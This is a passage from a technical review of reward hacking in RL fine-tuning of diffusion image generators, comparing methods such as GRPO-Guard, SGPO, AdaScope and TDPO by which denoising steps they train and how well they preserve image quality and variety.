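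The paper concludes that the early steps are not clipped and continue to over-optimize. This seems to conflict with its other conclusion, that the late steps have the largest gradients, by a factor of about 20, so training overfits to a narrow range of noise levels.

These findings are compatible because gradient size determines how large each update is, and clipping determines when the updates stop. Updates are large for the late denoising steps and small for the early ones, but for high-scoring pictures, clipping doesn't stop either. The small early updates can still add up over the 480 to 1,860 training steps of these runs.

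The large late gradients also come from the narrow bell curve. When the noise is small, moving the centre slightly changes the probability of the sampled picture a lot. He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, derived the size of the effect for Flow-GRPO. At noise level k, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture, the gradient is proportional to

√(Δ(1 − k)/k),

where Δ is the length of the step. For steps of equal length, this is nine times larger at k = 0.1 than at k = 0.9.

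The clipping measurements are evidence that hacking can happen at every step, but not that it happens especially in the early ones. The pattern may also vary between generators. In runs on FLUX.1-dev, Wang, Priye and colleagues found that clipping affected at least 96 percent of Flow-GRPO's ratios. With an average that high, some ratios in the early steps were almost certainly clipped too.

### What happens when clipping works

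To correct the ratio, GRPO-Guard first adds d²/(2s²) back to log r, which brings the mean to zero. It then multiplies the result by s, which leaves dz. In the example, the standard deviation becomes 0.01 at both steps, so the same clipping range restrains both. The method also divides each step's loss by the step's length. Together, these changes reduce the variation in gradients across steps from 20-fold to about 2.5-fold.

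Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the text-rendering reward, using PickScore as the gold score during training. They also tried the weighting from TempFlow-GRPO, which multiplies each step's loss by that step's noise. The table summarizes the results, with gradient sizes for the first update from each batch, when the old and new models are still the same.

| Method | Change | Gradient size | Result |
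|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | None | Larger at low noise | Gold score falls sharply |
| TempFlow-GRPO weighting | Loss × noise | Proportional to step length | Proxy rises faster, gold score falls sooner |
| Mean correction | Log-ratio centred on zero | Larger at low noise | Gold score falls much less |
| Ratio normalization | Log-ratio centred, then × noise | Proportional to step length | Gold score falls less again, proxy rises slightly more slowly |
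| GRPO-Guard | Ratio normalization, with loss ÷ step length | Roughly even | Moderate gain in proxy growth, much smaller fall in gold score |

Mean correction greatly reduced the hacking, even though it leaves most of the gradient in the late steps, as Flow-GRPO does. Ratio normalization also reduced the hacking, while the TempFlow-GRPO weighting made it start sooner, although both spread the gradient over the steps in the same way. These comparisons suggest that working clipping mattered more than how the gradient was distributed over the steps.

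Ratio normalization helped more than mean correction alone, which is the closest this experiment comes to testing the early steps. Mean correction alone leaves the early steps mostly unclipped. Ratio normalization also multiplies by the noise, which lets clipping affect those steps. But this multiplication also reduces the gradient from the late steps, so either effect could explain the extra benefit.

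Wang and colleagues also applied GRPO-Guard to DanceGRPO and FLUX.1-dev, where it again achieved higher gold scores at similar proxy scores. Gold averages are scaled so that the original model's is 1. With GenEval as the reward, DanceGRPO reached a proxy score of 0.80 and a gold average of 0.88, while GRPO-Guard reached 0.81 and 1.02. On text rendering, DanceGRPO reached a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold average of 0.96, while GRPO-Guard reached 0.89 and 1.02. GRPO-Guard's runs used a lower learning rate and a much narrower clipping range, so the changes to the formula may not account for the whole difference.

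A secondary result bears more directly on layout. After training on text rendering, the Flow-GRPO model scored 0.52 on GenEval, down from 0.63, while the GRPO-Guard model scored 0.65. The drop suggests that training damaged the pictures' content as well as their surface, though GenEval's automatic check could also be inaccurate on badly degraded pictures.

*UniGRPO* (2026), a method for models that reason in text before producing an image, also adopts this correction, ratio normalization, specifically to limit reward hacking. Ping and colleagues object that even a corrected ratio depends on the random draw z, so two pictures from the same model can fall on different sides of the limit by chance. Their method, Flow-DPPO, directly calculates how far the model has moved at each step, as d²/(2s²). It blocks an update only if this distance exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further.

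They trained two generators on several rewards together, including GenEval2, a newer test of whether pictures match complex prompts. The last three columns of the table show scores on prompts outside the training set and how far each model moved from the original.

| Generator | Method | GenEval2 | PickScore, other prompts | HPSv2, other prompts | KL divergence (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
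| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 22.07 | 0.349 | 3.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 22.32 | 0.354 | 3.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 22.58 | 0.360 | 2.49 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | Flow-GRPO | 46.8 | 22.62 | 0.357 | 0.79 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | GRPO-Guard | 49.0 | 21.99 | 0.349 | 1.01 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | Flow-DPPO | 57.7 | 22.90 | 0.368 | 0.49 |

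On Stable Diffusion, GRPO-Guard improved on Flow-GRPO in every column. On FLUX.2, it raised the GenEval2 score by about two points but moved further from the original model and did worse on the other prompts. Flow-DPPO did best on both generators. Its distance measure weights a given shift of the centre 25 times as heavily at a noise level of 0.1 as at 0.5, so it restrains the late, low-noise steps more tightly. Its success therefore doesn't particularly support the idea that unrestrained early steps are the main problem.

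### Giving the early steps more weight

If early steps are open to exploitation, training them harder should make hacking start sooner. TempFlow-GRPO trains them harder, for reasons unrelated to hacking. To find which steps most influence the reward, He and colleagues generated 24 pictures for each of 200 prompts and added random noise at only one denoising step, so that any difference in score had to come from that step. PickScore varied most when the noise came in the first three steps, and hardly at all when it came near the end.

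A policy gradient method can reinforce only the differences that appear among its samples, and the early steps give it the most variation in the proxy score. That variation comes from real improvements as well as flaws in the reward. It is larger in the early steps partly because the sampler adds more noise there.

Flow-GRPO's gradients are largest where the choices matter least, and the TempFlow-GRPO weighting compensates for this. At 1,200 training steps, the weighting raised the score on GenEval, which is a proxy, from 0.82 to 0.92. The full method, which also gives each denoising step its own reward, reached 0.95 in about 2,000 steps, compared with 5,600 for Flow-GRPO.

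When Wang and colleagues used the weighting for text rendering, learning sped up, but the gold score dropped much sooner. They attribute the earlier drop to the weighting letting certain steps dominate. A simpler explanation is that a faster method reaches every stage of over-optimization sooner. Ruling that out would require comparing the gold scores at the same proxy score, but the paper describes only when the decline began.

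The weighting also favours the early steps less than it seems to, because it makes the gradients equal only if all the steps have the same length. Many samplers take shorter steps at high noise, which leaves the late steps with larger gradients. So the result doesn't show what happens when early steps dominate training.

Lee and Ye (2025) come closer to testing this in *PCPO*. They point out that the balance between steps depends on the sampler. DanceGRPO uses the same noise level at every step, and its gradients are already weighted toward the short, high-noise steps more than their length justifies. Lee and Ye weighted each step in proportion to its length, which shifts training toward the later, longer steps. FLUX.1-dev then reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.360 in 148 epochs instead of 209.

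People also preferred the resulting pictures to DanceGRPO's, both at a checkpoint with a lower reward and at one with a higher reward, so stopping earlier doesn't fully explain the advantage. When Lee and Ye instead weighted every step equally, which favours the high-noise steps even more, the reward rose slightly faster at first and then fell behind.

Moving effort toward the late steps produced better pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the view that late-step training is what damages them. Lee and Ye also changed the training objective, though, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the weighting. DanceGRPO gives another reason to doubt the late-step view, because its gradients are much less concentrated in the late steps than Flow-GRPO's, yet its pictures still degraded badly in Wang and colleagues' experiments, with horizontal and vertical stripes across them. Very large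 late gradients evidently aren't necessary for reward hacking.

### What a hacked model does at each step

The most direct evidence about the early steps comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared a hacked model's intermediate estimates with the original's and found differences at every stage. In the noisiest steps, the hacked model's estimates already had a settled layout with the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, but little of the scene around them. In the last steps, the hacked model no longer refined small details as the original did.

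The early difference is hard to explain if rewards are exploited only in the late steps, because the early estimates should then look much the same in both models. But we can't tell from it which updates caused the change. An estimate made from a very noisy picture is roughly an average of all the pictures that could still follow. If a model has learned to produce nearly the same composition every time, those pictures share a layout, which shows up early in the estimates. The early layout may therefore reflect a general loss of variety. Clark and colleagues saw such a loss after training only the last denoising step, and that training also changed how their model behaved in the early steps.

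With text rendering as the reward, pictures from different points in training show the lettering taking up more and more of the image, until the pictures barely matched the rest of the prompt. The size and position of lettering are part of the layout, so by the end of training the model must have been behaving differently in the early steps, whichever updates caused the change.

### Does the reward determine the stage?

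Oversized lettering and missing furniture are very different from the glossy skin and strong colours that late-step training can produce, and the rewards differ too. GenEval and text rendering follow fixed rules, checking for objects or reading the words in the picture, while HPSv2 and PickScore are learned models of human preference. Perhaps rule-based rewards lead to hacking in the early steps and preference rewards to hacking in the late ones.

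*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two kinds of reward fail differently. A rule-based reward measures only certain attributes, so training can improve those at the expense of everything else. A learned reward scores the whole image but is accurate only for images like those in its training data.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) describe the contrast most clearly. When they trained on GenEval alone, the requested objects were there, but the backgrounds were often simplified or missing. Human-preference rewards instead led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. The hacking was typically more severe with rule-based rewards and could appear very early in training. (This means after few updates, and says nothing about early denoising steps.)

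Adding HPS, a preference reward, to GenEval brought back richer scenes and delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. This supports the explanation that backgrounds disappeared because GenEval does not reward them. A penalty for moving away from the original model helped less. Liang and colleagues found similar hacking with and without the penalty when they compared runs at similar rewards, although a more favourable result was reported for Flow-GRPO.

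The simple scenes and over-saturated colours that Hong and colleagues saw with Janus-Pro divide in a similar way, as do the scores. Training with an object detector as the reward lowered scores for aesthetics and human preference, while training with HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered measures of composition and agreement with the prompt. Combining the two rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained over-saturated.

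These studies are good evidence that the reward determines what kind of fault appears, but in both cases the link between the fault and a stage of denoising is an inference. Liang and colleagues trained diffusion models but describe the faults in the finished pictures without testing which denoising steps produced them. The same contrast appeared in Janus-Pro, which has no denoising steps, so the contrast doesn't depend on denoising, although denoising may determine when each fault develops in a diffusion model.

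Layout gives fairly strong evidence that the early steps behave differently in the hacked model. A detector probably finds a dog more easily against a plain background than in a crowded room. To produce the plain background, the generator has to leave the room out while the layout can still change, which is before the last few steps. As with the lettering, though, updates computed at other steps could have caused this difference.

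Rewards also don't match neatly to stages. PickScore is a preference reward, but under Flow-GRPO it led to distorted body proportions, which are hard to attribute to late-step texture. The stripes in DanceGRPO's pictures look like a fault of fine detail, yet they appeared in models trained on GenEval and text rendering. He, Ye and colleagues found blurry backgrounds, noise and artifacts together when they used text rendering as the reward. Shen and colleagues' comparison of early, late and full-range training doesn't resolve this, because it used only a preference reward and asked annotators only about surface faults.

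Some developers already act as if reward hacking happens in the late steps. *V-GRPO* (2026) trains FLUX.1-dev on four learned reward models. To limit reward hacking in its evaluation images, it uses the trained model for the first 80 percent of the denoising steps and the original model for the rest. This should remove faults in colour and texture that arise in the last steps, but it can't restore a background that the trained model left out at the start.

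The same kind of swap could test whether the reward determines the stage at which it is exploited. An experimenter would train one model on GenEval and another on a preference reward, then generate pictures with the trained weights active only in the early steps or only in the late ones, and the original weights active in the rest. If it does, the GenEval weights should remove backgrounds even when used only in the early steps, and the preference weights should produce glossy surfaces even when used only in the late steps. Restricting updates to early or late steps during training would also show which updates cause these changes.

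## Does discounting or masking late denoising steps reduce hacking?

Several training methods reduce or remove the preference reward for late denoising steps to stop the generator from exploiting it there. At similar proxy scores, these methods usually keep more variety in the images than ordinary training does. But most of them also make other changes, such as adding regularization toward the original model, and one method that trains the late steps most does nearly as well on some measures. The evidence that these methods reduce hacking is therefore stronger than the evidence that masking or discounting is the reason.

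### Shrinking the weight of late steps

Shen and colleagues' Direct-Align, a method for passing a reward's gradient to any noise level, discounts gradients from late denoising steps. Each update combines the gradients from several noisy versions of the same picture, weighting each by a factor λ(t) that shrinks toward the late steps.

Removing this discount made the pictures oversaturated and their textures unnatural. This is fairly direct evidence that the weight on late steps matters, since the reward and the training method stayed the same. However, removing a discount also makes the total gradient larger, so unless the optimizer compensated, the model without the discount also trained harder on the reward. Spreading the same total reduction evenly across all steps would have shown whether the position of the discount mattered.

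The discount didn't prevent hacking by itself, since Direct-Align included it in Shen and colleagues' main comparison and its pictures still lost realism.

Yang and colleagues discount the late steps much more steeply. They randomly choose which of 50 denoising steps to train on, with each step 10 percent less likely to be chosen than the one before (γ = 0.9). The first ten steps get about 65 percent of the training and the last ten get about 1 percent, which nearly masks them.

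The method learns from ranked pairs of images, which HPSv2 ranked in the larger experiment. The table compares discounting with weighting every step equally. The aesthetic score comes from a separate model that was not used in training.

| Model | HPSv2 (proxy) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (original) | 27.12 | 5.62 |
| Equal weights (γ = 1) | 29.04 | 5.94 |
| Discounted (γ = 0.9) | 30.09 | 6.31 |

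People preferred the discounted model's pictures to the equal-weight model's 65 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues wanted faster and better training, and they didn't measure hacking directly. Still, if the discounted model had reached its higher HPSv2 score by exploiting flaws in HPSv2, people should have liked its pictures less. The experiment doesn't show which model would degrade less if training continued until quality fell.

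Even a slight discount (γ = 0.99), which leaves the last step with about 61 percent of the first step's weight, made training faster and more stable than weighting all steps equally.

### Three stages with three rewards

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO), which applies the preference reward only in the middle of generation and uses separate rewards for the early and late steps.

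To find the boundaries between the stages, SGPO tracks two quantities. One is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the amount of image in the current noisy picture with the amount of noise. The other comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text. At each step, CLIP compares the network's estimate of the finished picture with the prompt, and SGPO records how much the similarity has changed since the previous step:

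ΔE(t) = CLIP(estimate at step t, prompt) − CLIP(estimate at step t − 1, prompt).

The early stage ends when the second derivative of the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero, meaning that the ratio is changing at a steady rate. The middle stage ends when the second derivative of ΔE approaches zero. Under the usual definition, the noise schedule fixes the signal-to-noise ratio in advance, so the first boundary would fall at the same step for every picture, while the second can vary with the prompt and the picture.

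| Stage | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early | λ × squared distance between the current picture and the initial noise | Leave the noisy stage quickly |
| Middle | Preference reward + ΔE × squared change in the estimated picture | Raise the preference score and explore |
| Late | −½ × squared distance between the estimated picture and the original model's output for the prompt | Stay close to the original model |

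In the middle stage, a large change in the estimated picture receives a bonus if it improves the match with the prompt and a penalty if it worsens the match. Yan, Peng and colleagues added this bonus and penalty to keep the model from producing only one kind of picture.

They restrict the preference reward to the middle stage because they think the final score is a poor guide to which early steps were good, and that late steps can raise it only by exaggerating details. In support, they prove that uncertainty about the finished picture falls throughout generation. If pixel values follow a bell curve with variance v, the remaining variance at a given step is

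1 / (1/v + s),

where s is the signal-to-noise ratio. With v = 1, the remaining variance is 0.9 when s is 1/9 and only 0.1 when s is 9.

The proof shows that late steps have little influence on the picture, but it doesn't show that models exploit the reward there. One could even argue the reverse, that a model has little opportunity to exploit the reward at steps that barely affect the picture. The concern about late steps makes most sense for rewards that respond strongly to changes people barely notice, and Kim and Sim found that some learned rewards do.

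### SGPO at a similar aesthetic score

Yan, Peng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images with high aesthetic scores, stopped training with each method when the score was close to 6, and compared the resulting models on twelve other measures. They ran SGPO on top of DDPO, Black and colleagues' policy gradient method. Of the other methods in the table, DPOK adds a KL penalty, D3PO learns from preferences without a reward model, and B2-DiffuRL starts by training only the last denoising steps.

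FID measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ, so lower is better. LPIPS measures how different the generated pictures look from one another, so higher means more variety. NIQE measures how far a picture's fine-scale statistics are from those of natural photographs, and lower is better.

| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | FID | ImageReward | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
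| Original model | 5.514 | Not given | 0.916 | 0.646 | 4.13 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 95.2 | 0.897 | 0.601 | 6.97 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 63.3 | 0.793 | 0.643 | 4.80 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 72.4 | 0.829 | 0.640 | 5.00 |
| B2-DiffuRL | 6.029 | 53.3 | 0.965 | 0.647 | 5.65 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 49.4 | 0.998 | 0.653 | 4.27 |

SGPO did best on all four of the other measures, but it raised the aesthetic score by 0.453, compared with 0.490 for DDPO. That 8 percent difference is unlikely to explain why SGPO's FID is almost 50 percent lower than DDPO's. DPOK and D3PO match SGPO more closely, with aesthetic scores within 0.01 of SGPO's, and their FIDs are still 14 and 23 points higher.

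The mismatch matters more for B2-DiffuRL because it had raised the aesthetic score by 14 percent more than SGPO, while its FID was only four points higher. At exactly the same aesthetic score, the two might have had similar FIDs.

SGPO's low FID may partly result from how the method defines its reward. The paper gives no FID for the original model, which suggests that the original model's images served as the reference set. If so, FID measures how far each method moved from that model, and SGPO's late-stage reward directly encourages staying close to it.

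ImageReward is more informative because SGPO scored higher on it than the original model, and staying close to the original can't explain that gain. The middle-stage bonus for fitting the prompt may have contributed, since ImageReward also takes the prompt into account.

SGPO appears to delay hacking rather than prevent it. Yan, Peng and colleagues compared the methods at a range of aesthetic scores and found that SGPO's other scores held up well when the aesthetic score was below 7. Later in training, those other scores declined slightly, which the researchers attribute to over-optimization, but they remained better than those of the other methods.

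SGPO was also applied to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, with PickScore as the reward. It beat Flow-GRPO on all five measures on new prompts, and people usually preferred its images. However, the compared models had equal amounts of training but not equal PickScores.

### What the late-stage reward contributes

Another experiment switched SGPO's three rewards on and off, this time with PickScore as the proxy. Inception Score rises when pictures are varied and easy to recognize, and spectral entropy rises with the amount of detail.

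| Rewards in use | Aesthetic score | CLIP | Inception Score | Spectral entropy | Hours to PickScore 22.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5.310 | 0.239 | 21.91 | 11.01 | 10.41 |
| Exploration at every stage | 5.674 | 0.241 | 22.59 | 11.73 | 8.02 |
| Early | 5.353 | 0.238 | 22.04 | 10.98 | 9.27 |
| Middle | 5.732 | 0.239 | 22.61 | 11.32 | 8.95 |
| Early and middle | 5.765 | 0.241 | 23.49 | 11.20 | 6.81 |
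| Middle and late | 5.730 | 0.244 | 22.19 | 11.92 | 7.69 |
| All three | 5.808 | 0.244 | 23.92 | 11.97 | 6.59 |

The late-stage reward improved the match with the prompt and the amount of detail, with or without the early-stage reward. Its effect on variety is unclear, because adding it raised the Inception Score when the early and middle rewards were both on but lowered it when only the middle one was on. The experiment didn't measure FID, so it can't show which stage was responsible for SGPO's low FID in the main comparison.

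It also doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because switching on the late-stage reward adds a pull toward the original model. If the late steps normally receive the preference reward, the switch also removes that reward; otherwise, the pull is the only change. Testing the mask would require comparing a model whose late steps receive the preference reward with one whose late steps receive no reward.

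In the second row, adding an exploration reward throughout generation, without dividing it into stages, produced almost three quarters of the full method's gain in aesthetic score and about the same share of its gain in detail. Much of SGPO's benefit may therefore come from encouraging exploration rather than from its schedule.

### Training only a middle window

*Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaScope, a method closer to a pure mask. AdaScope doesn't change the reward and trains only on a window of denoising steps. The window opens when the step-to-step change in CLIP similarity stabilizes, and closes when the change in the reward stabilizes. On average, it ran from about step 5 to step 32.

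AdaScope works with any policy gradient method, so Yan, Cheng and colleagues could compare the same method with and without it. The table shows the results when each model reached an aesthetic score of 7.

| Method | Hours of training | ImageReward | PickScore | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 21.4 | 0.581 |
| DDPO with AdaScope | 5.2 | 1.03 | 21.7 | 0.672 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 0.79 | 21.5 | 0.623 |
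| DPOK with AdaScope | 7.0 | 0.81 | 21.5 | 0.674 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 0.89 | 21.7 | 0.620 |
| D3PO with AdaScope | 13.5 | 0.76 | 21.6 | 0.665 |

Variety, as measured by LPIPS, increased for every method, including TDPO, which uses step-level rewards. It also increased for all four methods when the target was a PickScore of 22. The preference scores changed less consistently, and ImageReward fell for D3PO. Because the comparisons use equal proxy scores, differences in learning speed can't explain the greater variety. However, LPIPS doesn't measure realism, and random artifacts can also make images differ.

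This is the best evidence so far that a mask can reduce one symptom of hacking, but AdaScope masks early steps as well as late ones. Yan, Cheng and colleagues also tried fixed windows with different starting and ending points, but they reported only reward and training time for these, so we can't tell whether masking the early steps or the late ones preserved variety.

The supplement to *Do Less, Achieve More* also reports FID for models trained on PickScore. AdaScope reached a PickScore of 23.01 with an FID of 85, while DDPO reached 21.79 with an FID of 148. The PickScores aren't matched, but this makes AdaScope's result more impressive, because it had the higher proxy score and still had the lower FID. The supplement again gives no FID for the original model, so FID may again measure distance from that model. This comparison is fairer, though, because AdaScope doesn't add a reward for staying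 close to the original model.

The same group's *PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) stops generation early during training. It estimates how clean the current picture is and how well it matches the prompt. When both estimates level off, it skips the remaining steps and scores the picture as it is. *PAST* also applies a KL penalty that grows as the picture gets cleaner, so, like SGPO, it combines less late-step training with a stronger pull toward the original model. Its main reported results are an efficiency gain of up to 66.7 percent and an improvement of up to 29.5 percent in preference optimization, neither of which measures hacking.

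Some methods move the training window instead of masking the late steps throughout. MixGRPO, designed mainly to save computation, slides a window from the early steps toward the late ones as training progresses. It adds randomness only inside the window, so the differences between pictures come from the steps it is training. Flow-GRPO-Fast places short windows at random. The AdaScope supplement criticizes random placement for ignoring how the picture and its reward develop, and reports that AdaScope learned PickScore and text rendering better on Stable Diffusion 3.5. That comparison concerns the reward, so it doesn't show whether either kind of window reduces hacking.

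### Weighting steps by their influence

*Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF* proposes giving each step credit according to how much it could have changed the reward. Suppose a value model predicts the final reward after every step. The changes in its prediction add up to the difference between the actual reward and the initial prediction. If the changes are independent and follow bell curves with variances σ_t², the expected share of step t is

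σ_t² / (the sum of σ² over all steps).

For three steps with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 64, 29 and 7 percent.

To estimate the variances, the experimenters stopped generation at different steps, continued each partly finished picture in several ways, and measured how much the final rewards varied. The variation fell steadily as the stopping point moved later. If every later step can add randomness to the continuations, this decline is partly a consequence of the measurement. It would appear even if all steps were equally important, because later starting points leave fewer steps in which the pictures can diverge. He and colleagues added noise at only a single step, which avoids this problem, and they also found that early steps had the most influence on PickScore.

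Measuring these variances during training would take too long, so the method weights each step by the squared change in the noisy picture. It learned two to six times faster than the baselines. Part of that gain came from reusing pictures with especially high or low rewards. In a simpler test with fixed weights, favouring early steps worked better than favouring middle steps, and favouring late steps worked worst.

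Favouring early steps didn't prevent hacking. Images from later in training showed over-optimization with both DDPO and the new method. After 4,000 reward queries, the new method's images matched the prompt about as well as DDPO's or better for most rewards, but this compares the models at equal numbers of queries, not at equal reward. The weights also depend on a step's influence on the proxy, so a step can receive more weight because it offers many ways to exploit the reward.

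AdaScope usually skips the first few denoising steps because their connection to the final reward is unreliable, while selective weighting emphasizes them because they affect the reward most. Both methods train less on the late steps, and both learned faster than DDPO. This suggests that the late steps contribute little to learning the reward, whether or not they contribute to hacking.

### Methods that favour late steps

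In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) attribute the loss of variety during training to the early denoising steps. They started generating pictures with a DDPO-trained model and switched to the original model partway through. Most of the difference between the two models' final pictures came from the early steps, and switching after the halfway point changed the final pictures little.

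Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF) therefore concentrates on later steps. It adds noise to a clean image to return it to an intermediate step, then denoises it several times from there, training only on the steps from that point on. In the standard version, the starting points lie around steps 10, 20 and 30 of 40, so training always includes the last steps but never the first ones. A second version, HRF-D, chooses the starting point by weighing the gain in reward against the distance from the original image.

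Barceló and colleagues tested both versions on a generator of celebrity faces. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of picture in a sample.

| Model | Aesthetic score | Vendi score after aesthetic training | Incompressibility reward | Vendi score after incompressibility training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.11 | 10.34 | 17.26 | 10.34 |
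| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 | 21.59 | 8.63 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 | 23.81 | 9.84 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 | 38.77 | 10.30 |

With the aesthetic reward, HRF kept almost all the variety but achieved only a sixth of DDPO's gain, so it may have kept the variety only because it changed the model less. HRF-D's result is more convincing because it achieved about two thirds of DDPO's gain and lost only an eighth as much variety. But DDPO might also have kept much of its variety if its training had stopped at the same score.

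The incompressibility reward, which favours pictures that make large JPEG files, doesn't have this problem. Both versions of HRF reached higher rewards than DDPO and kept more variety. This is good evidence that skipping the early steps can protect variety, although the Vendi score can't distinguish useful detail from noise. Skipping them isn't always enough, since Clark and colleagues trained only the last step and their model still collapsed to nearly identical pictures.

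B2-DiffuRL, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Better Alignment*, also starts with the late steps, training only the last few before gradually extending the range back to the beginning. The late steps are always in the range, so they receive the most training.

It also compares only pictures that developed from the same half-finished one. At the start of each training range, the model continues a half-finished picture in several ways, and training uses only the best and worst results. Hu and colleagues explain the benefit with the prompt "a bear washing dishes". Cartoons tend to score higher than photographs for such prompts, so ordinary training can teach the model to draw only cartoons. Two continuations of the same half-finished cartoon have the same style, so the comparison between them has to depend on something else, such as whether the bear is washing dishes.

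When Yan, Peng and colleagues compared methods near an aesthetic score of 6, B2-DiffuRL had an FID of 53, against 95 for DDPO, and its LPIPS matched the original model's. These results are hard to explain if training the late steps is the main cause of hacking. However, B2-DiffuRL had a worse NIQE than DPOK and D3PO, which suggests more damage to fine detail. Late-step training may have caused that damage, while the method's comparisons between similar pictures preserved layout and style.

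## Does giving each denoising step its own reward help?

Masks and discounts mostly set a step's credit by its place in the sequence. Other methods base it on what happened at the step, either by training a second model to predict the final reward or by examining unfinished pictures. These methods usually learn faster than methods that credit every step equally. There is less evidence that they reduce hacking, because several of the papers mainly report the reward the generator was trained on. The clearest experiment with separate quality measures found that step rewards recovered between a third and a half of the lost quality on four of the five measures and none on the other.

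### A critic for unfinished pictures

The idea that a single reward for many steps encourages hacking goes back to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They argued that earlier methods judged only the finished picture and ignored the information in the intermediate ones, and that this mismatch could make a model overfit to the final score. Their method, Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), gives each step a credit of

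final reward − predicted reward.

A network called a critic predicts the finished picture's reward from the noisy picture at each denoising step. It consists of the reward model's image encoder and five small trainable layers, and it learns by comparing its predictions with the finished pictures' actual rewards.

Suppose a picture ends with an aesthetic score of 7. If the critic predicted 6 from an early, noisy version, that step gets a credit of 1. If it predicted 6.9 near the end, that step gets 0.1. Once the critic predicts well, late steps tend to get small credits because little about the outcome is still uncertain.

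This credit has less effect on the direction of training than it seems to. The prediction depends only on the picture before the step, so it is the same whichever next picture the sampler draws. Call it b. Its average contribution to the gradient is

b × (average gradient of log-probability over all possible next pictures) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Clipping aside, TDPO therefore makes the updates less erratic without changing their average direction, which is still toward a higher final proxy score. If TDPO reduces hacking, steadier updates may be a better explanation than a closer match between rewards and steps.

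TDPO also updates the generator more often. DDPO normally combines the gradients from all 50 denoising steps and makes two updates per epoch. TDPO updates the generator separately for each denoising step, or 100 times per epoch. When Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 100 updates per epoch, it learned faster but over-optimized more.

### Testing TDPO with other rewards

To measure hacking, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and plotted its score on a second reward against its score on the first, so that they could compare methods at the same proxy score. They used ImageReward to check training on aesthetic scores, PickScore to check training on HPSv2, and HPSv2 to check training on PickScore. In all three tests, TDPO scored higher on the second reward than DDPO and AlignProp. It also did better on eight animals that were not among the 45 in the training prompts.

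The most informative comparison is between TDPO and the faster version of DDPO, which had the same learning rate and number of updates but no critic. This comparison suggests that the critic helps, at least as other reward models measure quality. The example pictures are consistent with this. At an aesthetic score of about 7, DDPO tended to produce photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish", while AlignProp settled on one painting style. TDPO still produced both paintings and photographs.

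Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cause of hacking inside the critic. Networks trained by reinforcement learning can overfit to their earliest experience, so the researchers periodically reset neurons in the critic to fresh starting values. They called a neuron dormant if its output was always zero and active otherwise. Resetting the dormant neurons made hacking worse, as did resetting every neuron, though by less. Resetting only the active neurons every ten epochs reduced hacking more effectively than a KL penalty. They named this version TDPO-R.

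Their explanation is that dormant neurons protect against over-optimization. Since a dormant neuron adds nothing to the critic's predictions, any protection would have to come from limiting what the critic can learn. Resetting the active neurons also increased the share of dormant ones, so the critic had fewer working neurons when there was less hacking. Whatever the reason, TDPO and TDPO-R calculate step credit the same way, so TDPO-R's advantage over TDPO isn't evidence for step-level rewards.

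### Why a later comparison disagreed

TDPO did much worse in the comparison that Yan and colleagues ran for SGPO, their method that uses different rewards for the early, middle and late steps. Near an aesthetic score of 6, TDPO was among the most hacked methods, with a reported FID of 101.4. DDPO, which gives every step the same reward, had an FID of 95.2.

The two evaluations measured different things. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 score one picture at a time, so a generator that keeps producing nearly the same attractive picture can do well on all three. FID compares whole sets of pictures and gets worse when variety disappears. Zhang and colleagues assessed variety only by looking at examples, so TDPO could have done well in their evaluation while losing much of its variety. If FID measured distance from the original model here, harmless changes may also have worsened TDPO's score.

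Yan and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4 and compared the models at a lower aesthetic score. TDPO's frequent updates could make its results sensitive to the learning rate, since DDPO over-optimized more when given the same number of updates. Measuring FID and the other rewards on the same models, at several aesthetic scores, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

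### Crediting the change in score

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, calculate step rewards without a critic. Their method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, predicts the finished picture from the noisy one at each step and scores the prediction with the ordinary reward model. To get a clearer prediction, it runs five quick denoising steps without added randomness. Each step's credit is its gain:

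gain = predicted picture's score after the step − predicted picture's score before it.

A picture's gains add up to its final score minus the score predicted from the initial noise. All pictures in a group start from the same noise, so the picture with the highest final score also has the highest total gain. Savani and colleagues avoid rewarding the predicted scores directly because that would train the generator to make high-scoring predictions instead of a high-scoring final picture.

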